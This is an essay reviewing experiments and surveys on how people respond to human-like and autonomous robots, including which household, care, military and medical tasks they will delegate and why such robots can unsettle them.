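*Would Humans Want to Work Side-by-Side with Autonomous Robots* (2021) reports an experiment that tested part of this idea. Participants watched videos of robots doing various tasks. Some saw autonomous robots that could ignore human commands, and others saw robots that could only obey. On average, participants rated the autonomous robots as more useful, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also expected the autonomous robots to be harder to use and wanted less contact with them.

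The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that autonomy makes robots seem more useful. It isn't a fair test of operational autonomy, though, because the autonomous robots could also disobey. A vacuum that cleans the flat while you are out is convenient, but not if it ignores you when you tell it to stop. A better experiment would include a third robot that works alone but always obeys. It would also need to measure how much autonomy people would allow, since someone can find a robot useful and still want to supervise it.

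### Do human-likeness and usefulness work together?

Human-likeness might help more in some jobs than in others. *Matching Robot Appearance and Behavior to Tasks to Improve Human-Robot Cooperation* (Goetz, Kiesler and Powers, 2003) compared two hypotheses. The positivity hypothesis is that people respond best to an attractive, cheerful robot whatever it is doing. The matching hypothesis is that a robot's looks and manner should suit its task.

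Participants first looked at pairs of drawn robot heads and said which robot would suit various jobs. They generally preferred human-like heads for sociable work and machine-like heads for jobs such as security guard, although this pattern was weaker for male-looking heads than for female-looking ones.

Goetz and colleagues then tested behaviour by having a robot ask people to exercise. People exercised for 53 seconds when the robot was serious and 25 when it was playful. They also rated the serious robot smarter and the playful one wittier. In a third study, some people did the exercises while others guessed the flavours of jelly beans and invented recipes with them. People cooperated more with the playful robot on the jelly bean task and more with the serious one on the exercises. Playfulness helped only when it suited the task, as the matching hypothesis predicts.

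Goetz and colleagues measured which robots seemed suitable and how much people cooperated with them, but not moral standing. If their findings also applied to moral standing, looking human would raise a companion robot's standing more than a warehouse robot's.

In *Robots should be seen and not heard…sometimes*, Letheren, Jetten and colleagues (2021) varied a home robot's looks and social role separately, using 953 responses from US adults. Participants read about a robot that cooked dinner and saw a picture of it looking mechanical, humanoid or almost fully human. The robot cooked while its owner was at work, alongside the owner, or alongside the owner while chatting. It made dinner in every version, so its practical usefulness stayed roughly the same while the company it offered changed.

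The more human the robot looked, the more people liked it. Average liking was 3.16 out of 7 for the mechanical robot, 3.47 for the humanoid and 3.79 for the most human-looking one. People also liked the robot more when it cooked alongside its owner (3.54) than when it cooked alone (3.20). Liking was higher still when conversation was added (3.69), but that difference was not significant.

There was no sign that looks mattered more for a sociable robot than for a solitary one (*p* = 0.824). The two effects seem to add together, and the averages imply scores that range from about 2.9 for the mechanical robot that cooks alone to about 4.0, only the middle of the scale, for the most human-looking one that chats.

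This seems to conflict with the matching hypothesis, but Goetz and colleagues compared a much wider range of jobs. Every robot in Letheren and colleagues' experiment cooked dinner in a home, and a human appearance may suit that job whether or not the robot talks. People might feel differently about a human-looking robot that does a different kind of job, such as unblocking drains.

In Ladak and colleagues' experiment, having a human-like body instead of a robot-like one mattered about as much as being meant for companionship instead of business. But each effect is an average over all the other features, so we can't tell from them whether a human-like body matters more for a companion than for a business machine.

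There may not yet be an experiment that varies both human-likeness and usefulness and measures how much autonomy people would grant a robot. Letheren and colleagues came close without intending to, with a robot that cooks alone in the house while its owner is at work. People liked it less than the robots that cooked alongside them, perhaps because an unsupervised robot with access to the stove made them nervous or because it offered no company. But people may let a robot work alone without liking it, just as many leave a dishwasher running when they go out without feeling any affection for it.

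## Which tasks and decisions will people leave to a robot?

Many people already let a robot work alone at home. In a German survey from summer 2026, a third of respondents used a robot vacuum, seven percentage points more than in 2024. If the vacuum gets stuck under the sofa, its owner can pull it out. People are much warier of letting a robot act alone when its mistake could injure someone, but they often welcome robots in dangerous situations if a human still makes the decisions.

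### Housework and care

Bitkom, the trade association of Germany's digital industry, surveyed 1,159 people aged 16 and over. Bitkom's *Smart Home* (2026) reports that 48% would consider having a humanoid robot at home. A news agency report on the survey, dpa-AFX's *Fast jeder Zweite will Roboter im Haushalt helfen lassen*, breaks this down into 18% who said "definitely" and 30% who said "probably". 47% were against the idea.

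Bitkom also reported which tasks the interested people would give the humanoid. The table's right-hand column converts their answers into a rough share of all respondents, assuming the interested people are the 48%.

| Task | Share of interested people | Rough share of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying up | 87% | 42% |
| Putting away shopping | 77% | 37% |
| Cleaning | 73% | 35% |
| Cooking | 60% | 29% |
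| Looking after pets | 58% | 28% |
| Helping care for people | 55% | 26% |
| Repairs | 54% | 26% |

The 55% for care represents roughly a quarter of Germans, not a majority. Willingness falls as tasks get more delicate, but risk can't fully explain this, because people were no more willing to leave repairs to a robot than care, even though a badly mended shelf is less serious than a dropped patient. Perhaps people doubted that a humanoid could do repairs well.

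Among all respondents, 53% feared that humanoids would make them lose control over their own home. 46% agreed that the more human-like a robot is, the creepier they find it, so some of the people who said no may have objected to the robot's looks. The survey results don't show how closely people would supervise the robot; someone might let it cook only while standing next to it.

An international survey found even less enthusiasm for robot carers. Hexagon, which sells measurement technology and autonomous systems to industry, commissioned the survey of 9,000 adults and 9,000 children in nine countries in October and November 2025. According to Hexagon's *People want robots in warehouses and factories not hospitals or schools* (2026), 68% of adults would prefer a robot to a human for lifting and moving heavy items, and 52% for monitoring hazards. Only 12% would prefer a robot for looking after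 children or people who are sick or elderly, while 71% would prefer a human. The children's answers were similar, with 69% preferring a robot for lifting and 16% for care.

Much of the difference between Hexagon's 12% and Bitkom's 26% probably comes from the questions. Hexagon made people choose between a human and a robot, whereas Bitkom's respondents could let a humanoid help a nurse without wanting it to replace her. Blay Whitby, a technology ethicist whom Hexagon quotes, similarly says that most people reject care by a robot but accept technology that helps them stay independent at home, even when it is the same technology.

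Hexagon reports that 63% of adults were comfortable with robots in factories and warehouses, compared with 45% for hospitals and 39% for classrooms. The figure for homes was 46%, according to TechIntelPro's *Hexagon study reveals global divide in attitudes toward robotics*. Hexagon concludes that robots will first gain acceptance through industry. Its figures support this, though the company has industrial customers and therefore a commercial interest in the conclusion.

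Only 14% of adults wanted robots in charge at work, and 86% thought clear rules about what robots can and can't do were essential. Hexagon's definition of a robot covered both machines that work entirely on their own and machines that humans guide, so we can't tell how many of the 68% would let a robot lift heavy items unsupervised.

In Hexagon's *Robot anxiety is highest where robots are least visible*, 51% of adults named hacking or misuse as a concern about robots at work, compared with 41% for malfunction or physical harm and 41% for job losses. This suggests that people care about being able to stop a robot, since a hacked robot may no longer obey its owner.

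### A humanoid or a stairlift?

A humanoid could in principle do every household job, which should make it more useful than a machine that does only one. In *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance* (2025), Radka, Layne and Cakmak tested whether people agree, using AI-generated pictures of an older person receiving help with eight tasks from either a humanoid or a special-purpose robot, such as a stairlift or a feeding arm.

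In the first of two studies, 40 people in the United States and Britain said which robot they would prefer at home for each task. More than half chose the special-purpose robot for climbing stairs (28 people), getting around (27), vacuuming (25) and managing medication (23). Dressing was the only task for which more than half chose the humanoid (22). When asked about the tasks as a whole, 18 preferred a set of special-purpose robots, 15 preferred one humanoid, and 7 were happy with either.

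In the second study, 36 other people also said which robots they found unacceptable. Depending on the task, 17% to 56% ruled out the humanoid. Fewer than 20% ruled out the special-purpose robot for any task except cooking (33%). The cooking picture included a sharp utensil that one participant found a little scary.

Participants objected most strongly to the stairs task. The picture of the humanoid showed it carrying a person, and one participant would "absolutely not in a million years" want that. People worried that it would trip, glitch or run out of battery, even though Radka and colleagues had told everyone to assume that the robots had been extensively tested and approved by the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of medical devices. Official approval reassured some participants about other tasks, but most still weren't comfortable with this one.

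The humanoid's shape may not explain all of this, because the machines also differed in autonomy and availability. A stairlift makes one movement along a rail, while a humanoid on the stairs has to keep deciding where to put its feet, so people who chose the stairlift were also choosing a machine with much less operational autonomy. Stairlifts, motorised wheelchairs and robot vacuums are already on sale, whereas the special-purpose robots for dressing, cooking and laundry were speculative. The humanoid did better against the speculative ones, which suggests that people preferred machines they knew to work.

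Participants in the second study preferred a human helper to either kind of robot for eating, dressing and cooking. But most of them presumably didn't need such help and had to imagine needing it. At a workshop in 2025, the researchers asked a panel of six people with disabilities whether they would like a humanoid to help them with everyday tasks, and all six said no. Six people can't represent everyone who needs care, but the researchers note that the panellists already used robots for assistance at home.

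### Who controls the robot?

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, studied operational autonomy more directly by keeping the robot the same and changing who controlled it. Their 21 participants watched a video of Stretch, a wheeled household robot with one arm, and then read about four versions of it:

- a fully autonomous version, which runs the manufacturer's program and can start a task without a command
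- a version that learns from the user's demonstrations, and that the user can take over with a controller
- a version that a professional operates remotely
- a version that the user operates remotely

Participants rated the sense of agency they would have with each version, meaning how much they would feel in control of their actions and the results. The average ratings estimated from the researchers' statistical model were 3.4 out of 5 for the version the user operates, 2.5 for the one the user teaches, 1.5 for the fully autonomous one and 1.4 for the one a professional operates. Removing the robot's autonomy therefore did not increase users' sense of control if a stranger operated it instead. Someone who trusted the professional would rate that version about 2.6, close to the average for the one the user teaches.

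Participants also ranked the four versions for different household tasks. They tended to prefer the autonomous and user-taught versions for watering plants and fetching the post while the user is away. For feeding the dog or playing board games with a sick mother, their most common first choice was the version they would operate themselves. An overwhelming majority also ranked that version first for preparing a snack for a child with allergies and for fetching medication after surgery, tasks for which the fully autonomous version came last.

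Preferences moved towards user control as the tasks got riskier, as Yang, Patel and colleagues had predicted. However, the sample was tiny, and the researchers recruited it at an American university. Participants were aged 18 to 34, and nearly all were women. The tasks also differed in more than risk. For example, some participants wanted a human to control the robot during the board game because they thought the mother would feel less lonely.

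The researchers recommend robots that users can program, because such robots work alone but let their owners keep some sense of control. That seems sensible, but the user-taught robot also came with an emergency controller, so people may have liked it because they could step in, whether or not they had taught it anything.

### Decisions about life and death

Research on lethal robots shows the same pattern at much higher stakes. Moshkina and Arkin's *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (2007) analyses 430 responses to their online survey, which the US Army Research Office funded. It compares a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control, and an autonomous robot that makes its own decisions under the same rules of engagement as a soldier. The table shows the share of respondents who found each acceptable in each of six roles.

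| Role | Soldier | Soldier-controlled robot | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 91% | 93% | 85% |
| Sentry | 88% | 87% | 73% |
| Hostage rescue | 92% | 74% | 41% |
| Direct combat | 81% | 68% | 40% |
| Prison guard | 79% | 63% | 40% |
| Crowd control | 78% | 54% | 30% |

Autonomy made little difference to people's acceptance of robots for reconnaissance, which is dangerous work but needn't involve hurting anyone. It made the most difference for hostage rescue and crowd control, where a robot might harm civilians. On questions that involved taking human life, acceptance of the autonomous robot averaged 33% across four kinds of warfare, and 25% among the 116 respondents with no background in robotics, the military or policymaking.

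These percentages are a poor guide to public opinion, then or now, because the respondents were volunteers, 89% were men, and more than half had done robotics research. The comparisons between roles are more reliable because the same people judged all six.

59% of respondents thought it acceptable for an autonomous robot to refuse an unethical order, and 25% disagreed. More people would let a robot decide not to kill than decide to kill. Attitudes may be similar in medicine. *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* (2020) describes research by Laakasuo suggesting that people may find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to disobey for the sake of a patient's autonomy. People may see refusal as a safety feature, like the care robot's program for withholding a second dose of pills, without recognising a robot's right to refuse.

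*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of decisions that affect human lives or freedom. The machines were computer systems, including the program of a self-driving car, so the results may not carry over to a robot with a face and arms. In most of the studies, participants read about either a computer or a human making a decision, and rated from 1 to 5 how permissible it was for that computer or person to make it.

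| Decision | Computer | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 2.80 | 4.33 |
| Whether to grant parole | 1.80 | 3.42 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 1.91 | 2.81 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 |
| A missile strike that kills four children | 1.69 | 2.97 |

In the surgery and missile scenarios, people objected more to the computer than to the human, although both made the same choice with the same result. This suggests that people don't object only because they expect computers to make worse decisions. A good outcome made both decision-makers more acceptable, but the human remained more acceptable than the computer.

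Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion partly to the belief that machines can't fully think or feel. Their evidence comes from mediation analyses, which can't establish the cause here, just as they couldn't in the HK-12 experiment. In a better test, the researchers gave the surgery computer an expressive voice and had it describe its own emotions. Its permissibility rating hardly changed (2.43, against 2.29 for a flat voice and no emotions). But that test wasn't decisive either, because listeners rated the expressive computer's capacity to feel at only 1.95 out of 5, so they may not have believed it.

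### Robots that watch and warn

People are much happier for a machine to contribute to a serious decision than to make it. Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about the child's surgery. Four chose the computer, 32 the doctor, and 64 the doctor with advice from the computer. The more recent Rutgers survey also found that people were reluctant to give AI the final say, including in medical care.

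In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 US adults in April 2026 about machines that notice a problem and tell somebody. Participants had to assume each machine performed at least as well as an average human. They then rated, among other things, whether they would seek out the service for themselves. The table shows their average ratings for two kinds of robot, converted to a scale from 0 to 1 on which 0.5 is neutral.

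| What the robot does | Autonomous | Remotely operated |
|---|---|---|
| At home, alerts you when an elderly parent falls | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| In hospital, gives directions when you look confused | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| In hospital, alerts staff when you are in severe distress | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| At home, suggests a break when you are overwhelmed | 0.49 | 0.43 |

The most popular robot watches for falls, a job the researchers classed as higher-stakes, and the least popular suggests breaks, a lower-stakes job. This suggests that people don't simply want robots to have less autonomy when the stakes are higher. The fall robot was probably popular because it only raises the alarm and leaves the rest, including any treatment, to a human. A false alarm also does little harm compared with leaving a parent on the floor all night. However, the scenarios differed in setting, stakes and role, so Mathur and colleagues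 can't say which of these mattered.

People didn't find robots more appealing when a human operated them, and may have slightly preferred autonomous ones. This fits the low ratings that participants gave Stretch when a stranger was operating it. Privacy is one plausible reason. When asked what a robot at home could record and store locally, 76.5% would let an autonomous robot use speech from their conversations with it, but only 66% would allow this if a human operator was involved. People who say they want human control may mean control by themselves or a doctor, not by an unknown employee watching through a camera.

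Participants were also more willing to let other people have these machines than to use them themselves. They rated how glad they were that a service existed for others about 0.2 points higher than how much they wanted to seek it out. This may be partly because some of them had no elderly parent to watch over. Still, polls will probably find more support for making care robots available than for having one personally.

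### Does usefulness buy delegation?

People seem willing to trade control for better results when a machine is plainly better than a human. In another of their studies, Bigman and Gray asked 201 people whether a doctor or a computer should decide about a child's surgery. When both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate rose to 95% and the doctor's stayed at 75%, 72% chose the computer.

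This is strong evidence that usefulness can lead people to delegate a decision to a machine, even when a child's life is at stake. But participants could not choose to combine the doctor and the computer, an option most of the 100 participants in the other study had wanted. The computer's advantage was also unusually obvious. When each participant in a further experiment judged only one decision-maker, greater expertise did not reduce the aversion to the computer. Even among people who could compare the two, 28% chose the doctor, whose decisions went wrong five times as often.

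Many people will let a robot do chores alone, such as tidying or watering the plants, even if it is no better at them than a human, because it saves them the trouble and its mistakes are minor and usually reversible. They give even a useful robot much less independence when its actions could injure somebody, as when it carries a person downstairs or prepares food for a child with allergies. Most people then want to control the robot themselves or use a simpler machine. For life-and-death decisions, they generally want the machine to advise and a human to decide, unless they have to choose one or the other and can see that the machine is far better.

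How dangerous a situation is seems to affect people's willingness to use a robot less than what the robot can do in it. People accept robots for scouting a battlefield, monitoring hazards and watching for falls, which are useful because somebody might get hurt, but they object when the robot itself could hurt someone and nobody could stop it in time. This is an inference from studies that addressed different questions. An experiment that varied a task's risk and the user's ability to stop the robot separately would show which of the two limits what people will leave to a robot.

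## Why can a human-like, independent robot put people off?

A human-like body tends to make people more protective of a robot. Yet many Germans in Bitkom's survey found robots creepier the more human-like they were, and feared losing control over their home. These findings are compatible because someone can find a robot creepy and still think it wrong to kick it.

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the unease. Robots that look almost human may be eerie, robots may threaten people's livelihoods or their sense of being special, and people may feel torn between a robot's benefits and its risks. Across the experiments, a robot that merely acts on its own seems to bother people much less than one that might disobey them.

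### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as the robots become more human-like, but only up to a point. A robot that looks almost human, with something slightly wrong, repels people. If a robot became indistinguishable from a human, liking would rise again to about the level people feel for one another. The dip in liking just before full human-likeness is called the uncanny valley.

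The evidence for this curve is mixed. For example, Letheren and colleagues' participants liked the almost fully human kitchen robot best, although that is roughly where the dip should be.

In *Feeling Robots and Human Zombies* (2012), the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed that a human-like appearance is unsettling because it makes a robot seem able to feel. People expect machines not to have feelings, and a face that suggests fear or pain conflicts with that expectation.

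The researchers recruited 120 people at subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and showed each a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw its human-like face, and others saw it from behind, with only its wiring and electrical parts visible. People who saw the face felt more uneasy (1.77 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5) than people who saw the back (1.32). They also thought Kaspar was more capable of feeling pain and fear (1.71 against 1.30), but no more capable of planning and self-control. The more capable of feeling people thought Kaspar was, the more uneasy they were, but how capable of planning they thought it was didn't predict their unease.

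The gap in unease was about 0.65 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but even the people who saw the face were barely uneasy. The more human-looking version was creepier, but with only two versions of the robot, the experiment couldn't show whether an even more human-looking one would be less creepy, as the uncanny valley predicts.

Gray and Wegner then tested whether feelings are unsettling without a human-like face. They asked 45 people to read about a supercomputer, and another 44 to look at a picture of a man and read about his mental capacities. The table shows how uneasy each description made people.

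| Description | Average unease (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Computer: like a normal one, but more powerful | 1.22 |
| Computer: plans ahead and acts independently | 1.36 |
| Computer: feels hunger, fear and other emotions | 3.27 |
| Man: normal | 1.88 |
| Man: cannot plan or make goals | 1.98 |
| Man: cannot feel pain, pleasure or fear | 2.88 |

Participants found the computer with feelings far more unsettling than the one that could plan, although neither had a face. This is better evidence than the Kaspar video because the researchers decided which participants read about feelings. Each group had only about 15 people, but the difference is much too large to be due to chance.

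It is less clear that a clash with expectations explains the result. Another 28 people rated how well words such as "hunger" and "self-control" describe typical humans and typical computers. The gap was about the same for words like "hunger" as for words like "self-control", so people didn't report that feelings would be more out of place in a computer than self-control. Gray and Wegner suggest that people have deeper expectations than they report, which may be true but is hard to check. They also acknowledge that monkeys show an uncanny valley, so seeing a mind in something is probably not the only cause.

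Unfamiliarity may be part of the explanation. Computers that plan were already familiar in 2012, but a computer that gets hungry was a strange idea and still is. Grundke's dissertation reports two online experiments, with 335 and 536 people, in which participants found robots that read thoughts eerie and were less averse to robots that read emotions. Unfamiliarity could explain this difference, since people are used to others reading their emotions but not their thoughts.

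Apparent feelings can also make a robot more likeable. *Humanization of robots* (Giger, Piçarra and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which adults who played chess with a robot found it friendlier when it was programmed to mimic empathy. A robot that sympathizes with its opponent is presumably easier to like than a supercomputer that feels fear.

Feelings may therefore have opposing effects on a robot's moral standing. People are more reluctant to sacrifice a robot after reading that it has feelings, but they may also be less comfortable having it around.

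### Robots as a threat

Psychologists who study relations between groups distinguish realistic threats, which are threats to a group's jobs, resources and safety, from identity threats, which are threats to what makes the group distinctive. *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) applied this distinction to robots. Participants in the United States watched a video of robots performing various tasks. The researchers presented the robots to some participants as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to follow commands.

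People who watched the supposedly autonomous robots saw robots in general as a greater threat, both to work and safety (realistic threats) and to human uniqueness. They also had more negative attitudes to robots and were more opposed to robotics research. In a mediation analysis, both kinds of threat helped to account for these differences, and realistic threats often accounted for more. People's worries about work and safety may therefore matter more than their worries about human uniqueness.

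As in the HK-12 experiment, though, the mediation analysis can't show whether the sense of threat or the dislike of robots came first. A bigger problem is that the autonomous robots could also disobey, as in the 2021 experiment on working alongside robots, so people may have felt threatened by the disobedience rather than by robots working unsupervised.

#### When a robot is better than us

A robot that looks human may seem more threatening, but perhaps only if it is also very capable. In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) showed 311 Americans a mock documentary about advances in robotics. It included an interview with either Geminoid HI-2, an android replica of its engineer, or Nao, a small humanoid robot. Both robots answered in the same recorded voice. Some participants heard that the new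 robots could outperform humans at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. The others heard only that the robots could do these things.

Among people told that the robots could outperform humans, those who had seen the android found robots more threatening and supported robotics research less than those who had seen Nao. Among people not told this, the two groups felt about equally threatened, and support for research was, if anything, slightly lower among those who had seen Nao.

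This is one of the few experiments to vary both a robot's looks and something close to its usefulness. People were warier of the android when it could lift more and solve problems better than a human, although these abilities ought to make a robot more useful. The researchers used only one robot of each type. In a pilot study, people rated the android at 5.10 out of 7 for human-likeness and Nao at 4.05, so the experiment compared two fairly human-like robots and didn't include an obvious machine.

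#### Androids as impostors

In *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten used photographs they collected in 2013 to compare mechanical robots (such as a robot snake), humanoids, and androids that look like copies of real people. They proposed that androids threaten human distinctiveness because they could pass as human. People often react harshly to impostors, such as a meat-eater who claims to be vegetarian, because impostors blur the boundary of the group they pretend to belong to.

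In the first study, 182 Italians each saw pictures of one robot and rated their agreement with four statements about damage to humans and their identity, for example that the robot seems to lessen the value of human existence. In the second study, 51 psychology students rated all three types of robot and also said how much each type blurs the line between humans and machines. All scales ran from 1 to 7.

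| | Mechanical | Humanoid | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to humans (first study) | 2.19 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Damage to humans (second study) | 2.78 | 3.08 | 4.16 |
| Blurs the human–machine line (second study) | 1.73 | 2.72 | 4.47 |

Androids caused the most concern in both studies. In the second, the belief that androids blur the line between humans and machines partly accounted for that concern, as the impostor idea predicts. But the researchers overstate the result when they say that, on average, people judged introducing androids into society to be harmful. In the first study, people on average disagreed that androids would do damage (3.23, where 4 is neutral), and in the second the average was barely above neutral.

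In the first study, the robots' looks accounted for the concern, but the feelings that people saw in the robots did not. This seems to contradict Gray and Wegner, who traced unease to apparent feelings, but the two teams asked about different things. Someone might feel calm while watching an android for 12 seconds and still worry about what a world full of androids would do to human relationships.

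Ferrari and colleagues' measure of looks may also have biased the comparison. One of its three statements was that the robot looks "too much like a human", which is partly a complaint. People who worried about androids would tend to agree with it, which would make looks seem more important than they were.

### Mixed feelings

A person who gives a robot a rating in the middle of the scale, such as 4 out of 7, may have no opinion of it or may be ambivalent, with strong positive and strong negative views at once. Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Robocalypse?*, predicted that more autonomy would make people more ambivalent, because an autonomous robot seems both more helpful and riskier.

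Researchers gave 163 German university students a picture and a description of VIVA, a social robot for the home that was still in development. In the low-autonomy version, VIVA moves and recharges on command and plays music when its owner asks. In the high-autonomy version, it decides for itself when to move and recharge, greets its owner and suggests music.

Students listed their positive and negative thoughts about having VIVA at home. The researchers calculated an ambivalence score of (P + N)/2 − |P − N|, where P is the number of positive thoughts and N the number of negative ones. Three thoughts of each kind give a score of 3 − 0 = 3, while five positive thoughts and one negative thought give 3 − 4 = −1. Students also rated how conflicted they felt.

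Autonomy did not affect the score based on listed thoughts, which averaged 2.12 for the less autonomous robot and 2.02 for the more autonomous one. But students reported feeling more conflicted about the more autonomous robot (4.27 out of 7, against 3.96). Stapels and Eyssel report that this difference was significant, but no longer so once they controlled for technology commitment, which is people's readiness to engage with new technology and their confidence in using it. Students with more technology commitment felt slightly less conflicted (*r* = −0.17).

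There was little evidence of an effect of autonomy even before the adjustment for technology commitment, so the adjustment probably didn't explain one away. The published averages and standard deviations imply a *p* of about 0.09 for a simple comparison of the two groups, and the adjusted *p* was 0.078. The test that the researchers describe as significant seems to have measured the combined effect of autonomy and technology commitment.

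The experiment also had little chance of detecting an effect because students saw little difference in autonomy between the two versions of VIVA. They rated the more autonomous one 4.55 and the other 4.18, a much smaller gap than in the researchers' pilot study.

However, students liked the more autonomous robot better (5.18 against 4.76) and found its behaviour more socially acceptable, but they were no more willing to live with it than with the less autonomous one. Only 43 of the 163 students wanted either version at home, and the more conflicted they were, the less likely they were to want one.

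When students listed drawbacks, they mentioned privacy and data security 143 times, dependence on the robot or similar losses of their own autonomy 81 times, and threats such as the robot "becoming autonomous" only 22 times. With a talking robot at home, people may worry more about data leaks than about the robot rebelling.

VIVA takes the initiative, but nothing in its description suggests that it would refuse an order. The same is true of Gray and Wegner's planning supercomputer, which made people hardly any more uneasy than an ordinary one. The robots that people found threatening in Złotowski and colleagues' experiment could disregard commands. Because the experiments differed in many other ways, these results only tentatively suggest that people object more to losing control over a robot than to its acting independently.

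### Judging a decision by the decision-maker's face

A robot's looks may also affect what people think of its decisions. Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis (2021), in *Moral Uncanny Valley*, tested this with moral dilemmas in which someone must either sacrifice one person to save several or refuse to. Participants saw a picture of the decision-maker next to each dilemma and rated how moral its decision was, from 1 to 7. Depending on the group, the decision-maker was one of the following:

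- an ordinary man
- Asimo, Honda's humanoid, which is plainly a robot
- Sonny, the android from the film *I, Robot*
- "iClooney", a blend of Sonny and a human face

People in earlier research had found Sonny somewhat creepy and iClooney very creepy. In the first experiment, 150 people at a public library in Finland judged decisions by these two as less moral than the same decisions by the man or Asimo. A second experiment with 398 people online had the same result. The published figures imply that looking creepy lowered a decision-maker's morality rating by about 0.7 points in the library and 0.4 points online.

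That penalty is modest. The decision itself mattered more, since online participants rated refusing to sacrifice someone 1.1 points higher than sacrificing them. Creepiness may not explain the penalty, because people didn't judge iClooney significantly more harshly than Sonny. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people may instead have reacted to the difficulty of telling whether they were looking at a human or a robot. Because the study used only one picture of each decision-maker, something else about Sonny's face could also be responsible.

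The researchers conclude that people aren't averse to robots' moral decisions as such, since participants judged Asimo's decisions about as favourably as the man's. Bigman and Gray did find an aversion, perhaps because they asked whether a machine should be allowed to make the decision, whereas participants in this study judged the decision itself. A patient might agree with a robot's choice of treatment and still think that a doctor should have made it. The moral uncanny valley is therefore evidence about how people judge robots that already make decisions, not about whether people would let robots make them.

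### Meeting a very human-like robot

Most of these experiments used pictures, short videos or written descriptions, but people who meet a very human-like robot in person often react more warmly. Ferrari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 24 people interacted with an android, and 45 of the 70 reported comments included positive feelings.

In May and June 2025, Heisler, Randecker and Becker-Asano put a very human-like robotic head called Kim in Stuttgart's tourist information office, building authority and city library to answer questions (*A Case Study on the Acceptance of a Humanoid Robotic Head*, 2026). Kim used a language model to compose its answers, could speak many languages, and yawned if nobody had talked to it for a while.

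Forty-nine people filled in a questionnaire. Their average intention to use the robot was 5.2 out of 7 at the tourist office, 5.0 at the library and 4.5 at the building authority. They found it easy to use, with averages between 5.7 and 6.4. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated how useful the robot would be to them there that day at 7.0, 7.7 and 5.5 respectively. The differences between places could be due to chance, especially as only seven people responded at the building authority.

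Ten visitors complained that Kim took too long to answer and five commented that it seemed uncanny, so slow replies seem to have been the more common annoyance. Seven called it funny, nice or innovative.

However, anyone who found Kim repellent could have walked past without filling in a questionnaire, and nine of the 49 had come specially to see it. The researchers also didn't compare Kim with a less human-like head, so visitors might have liked a plainer robot even more. Kim was also unthreatening because it had no arms or legs and listened only when a visitor switched on the microphone. The study shows that some people will happily use a very human-like robot to find a library book, but it doesn't show whether they would let one with a body work unsupervised.

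On a street, people can't choose whether to meet a robot, and they may not know what it is doing there. In *Robots in the City* (November 2026), Jang, Lee and colleagues showed 25 volunteers pairs of AI-generated images of streets in Seoul. The images in each pair differed only in whether they showed a humanoid, a small delivery robot or no robot. The volunteers chose the street that looked safer.

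Respondents chose the street with the delivery robot over the empty one 59% of the time, but the street with the humanoid only 28% of the time. They chose each robot's street more often at night, and the humanoid's share rose from 19% in daytime scenes to 37% in night scenes. Some respondents wrote that a robot would be reassuring on a dark street, but others were afraid of meeting a humanoid there. One man had seen a YouTube video of a humanoid thrashing about after a fall and worried about bumping into one.

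A woman in her thirties felt especially uneasy about the humanoid because she found it hard to know its purpose and role, even though Jang and colleagues had told all respondents that it patrols the street for security and helps pedestrians. The study had only 25 respondents, so it can't show how common her reaction is, but it is easy to understand. A small box on wheels looks as if it is delivering something, whereas a machine shaped like a person could be there to do almost anything, and a sentence of explanation may not reassure people.

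## Who is more willing, and can their minds be changed?

People disagree about what robots are owed. Younger people and those who often deal with robots tend to be more sympathetic, but a taste for science fiction predicts sympathy better than either age or contact with robots. People's answers can also shift after a minute or two of reading, though mostly from opposition towards neutrality.

### Age, education and experience

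Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, asked 283 Americans about "robots/AI", defined to include virtual copies of human brains and machines that don't exist yet. The participants were paid volunteers from Prolific. They were young (34 on average) and mostly liberal, and 39% owned a robot or AI device, so they don't represent the American public.

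The researchers measured moral exclusion by how strongly people rejected statements such as "considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too". The average was 5.00 out of 7, which leans towards exclusion. The table shows how strongly various traits were associated with exclusion. Each coefficient (β) is the expected difference in exclusion, in standard deviations, for a one standard deviation increase in the trait, after controlling for some of the other traits. A negative coefficient means that people with more of the trait tended to exclude less.

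| Trait | β |
|---|---|
| Thinking machines count for less because they aren't biological | 0.48 |
| Techno-animism (seeing spirit or life in technology) | −0.38 |
| Being a science fiction fan | −0.36 |
| Positive emotions towards robots/AI | −0.29 |
| Frequent contact with robots/AI | −0.19 |
| Conservative politics | 0.17 |
| Age | 0.12 |
| General tendency to anthropomorphise | −0.07 |

The last three could be due to chance, and education made no clear difference either. Demographic background and frequency of contact together accounted for 13% of the variation in exclusion. Adding all the attitudes and emotions raised this to 70%.

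That 70% is less impressive than it looks, because some of the attitudes are nearly the same as exclusion. One statement used to measure the top trait in the table was "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans". We would expect people who agreed with that to exclude machines too. The result for science fiction fans is more informative, since being a fan doesn't commit anybody to a moral view. Stories about robots may make people more sympathetic, or people who are already sympathetic may enjoy the stories more.

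The same doubt applies to contact with robots, since people who like robots probably seek them out. The measure also averaged how often people interact with robots or AI and how often they read or watch something about them. Someone who watches a robot film every week but has never interacted with a robot could therefore score as highly as someone who owns a robot vacuum.

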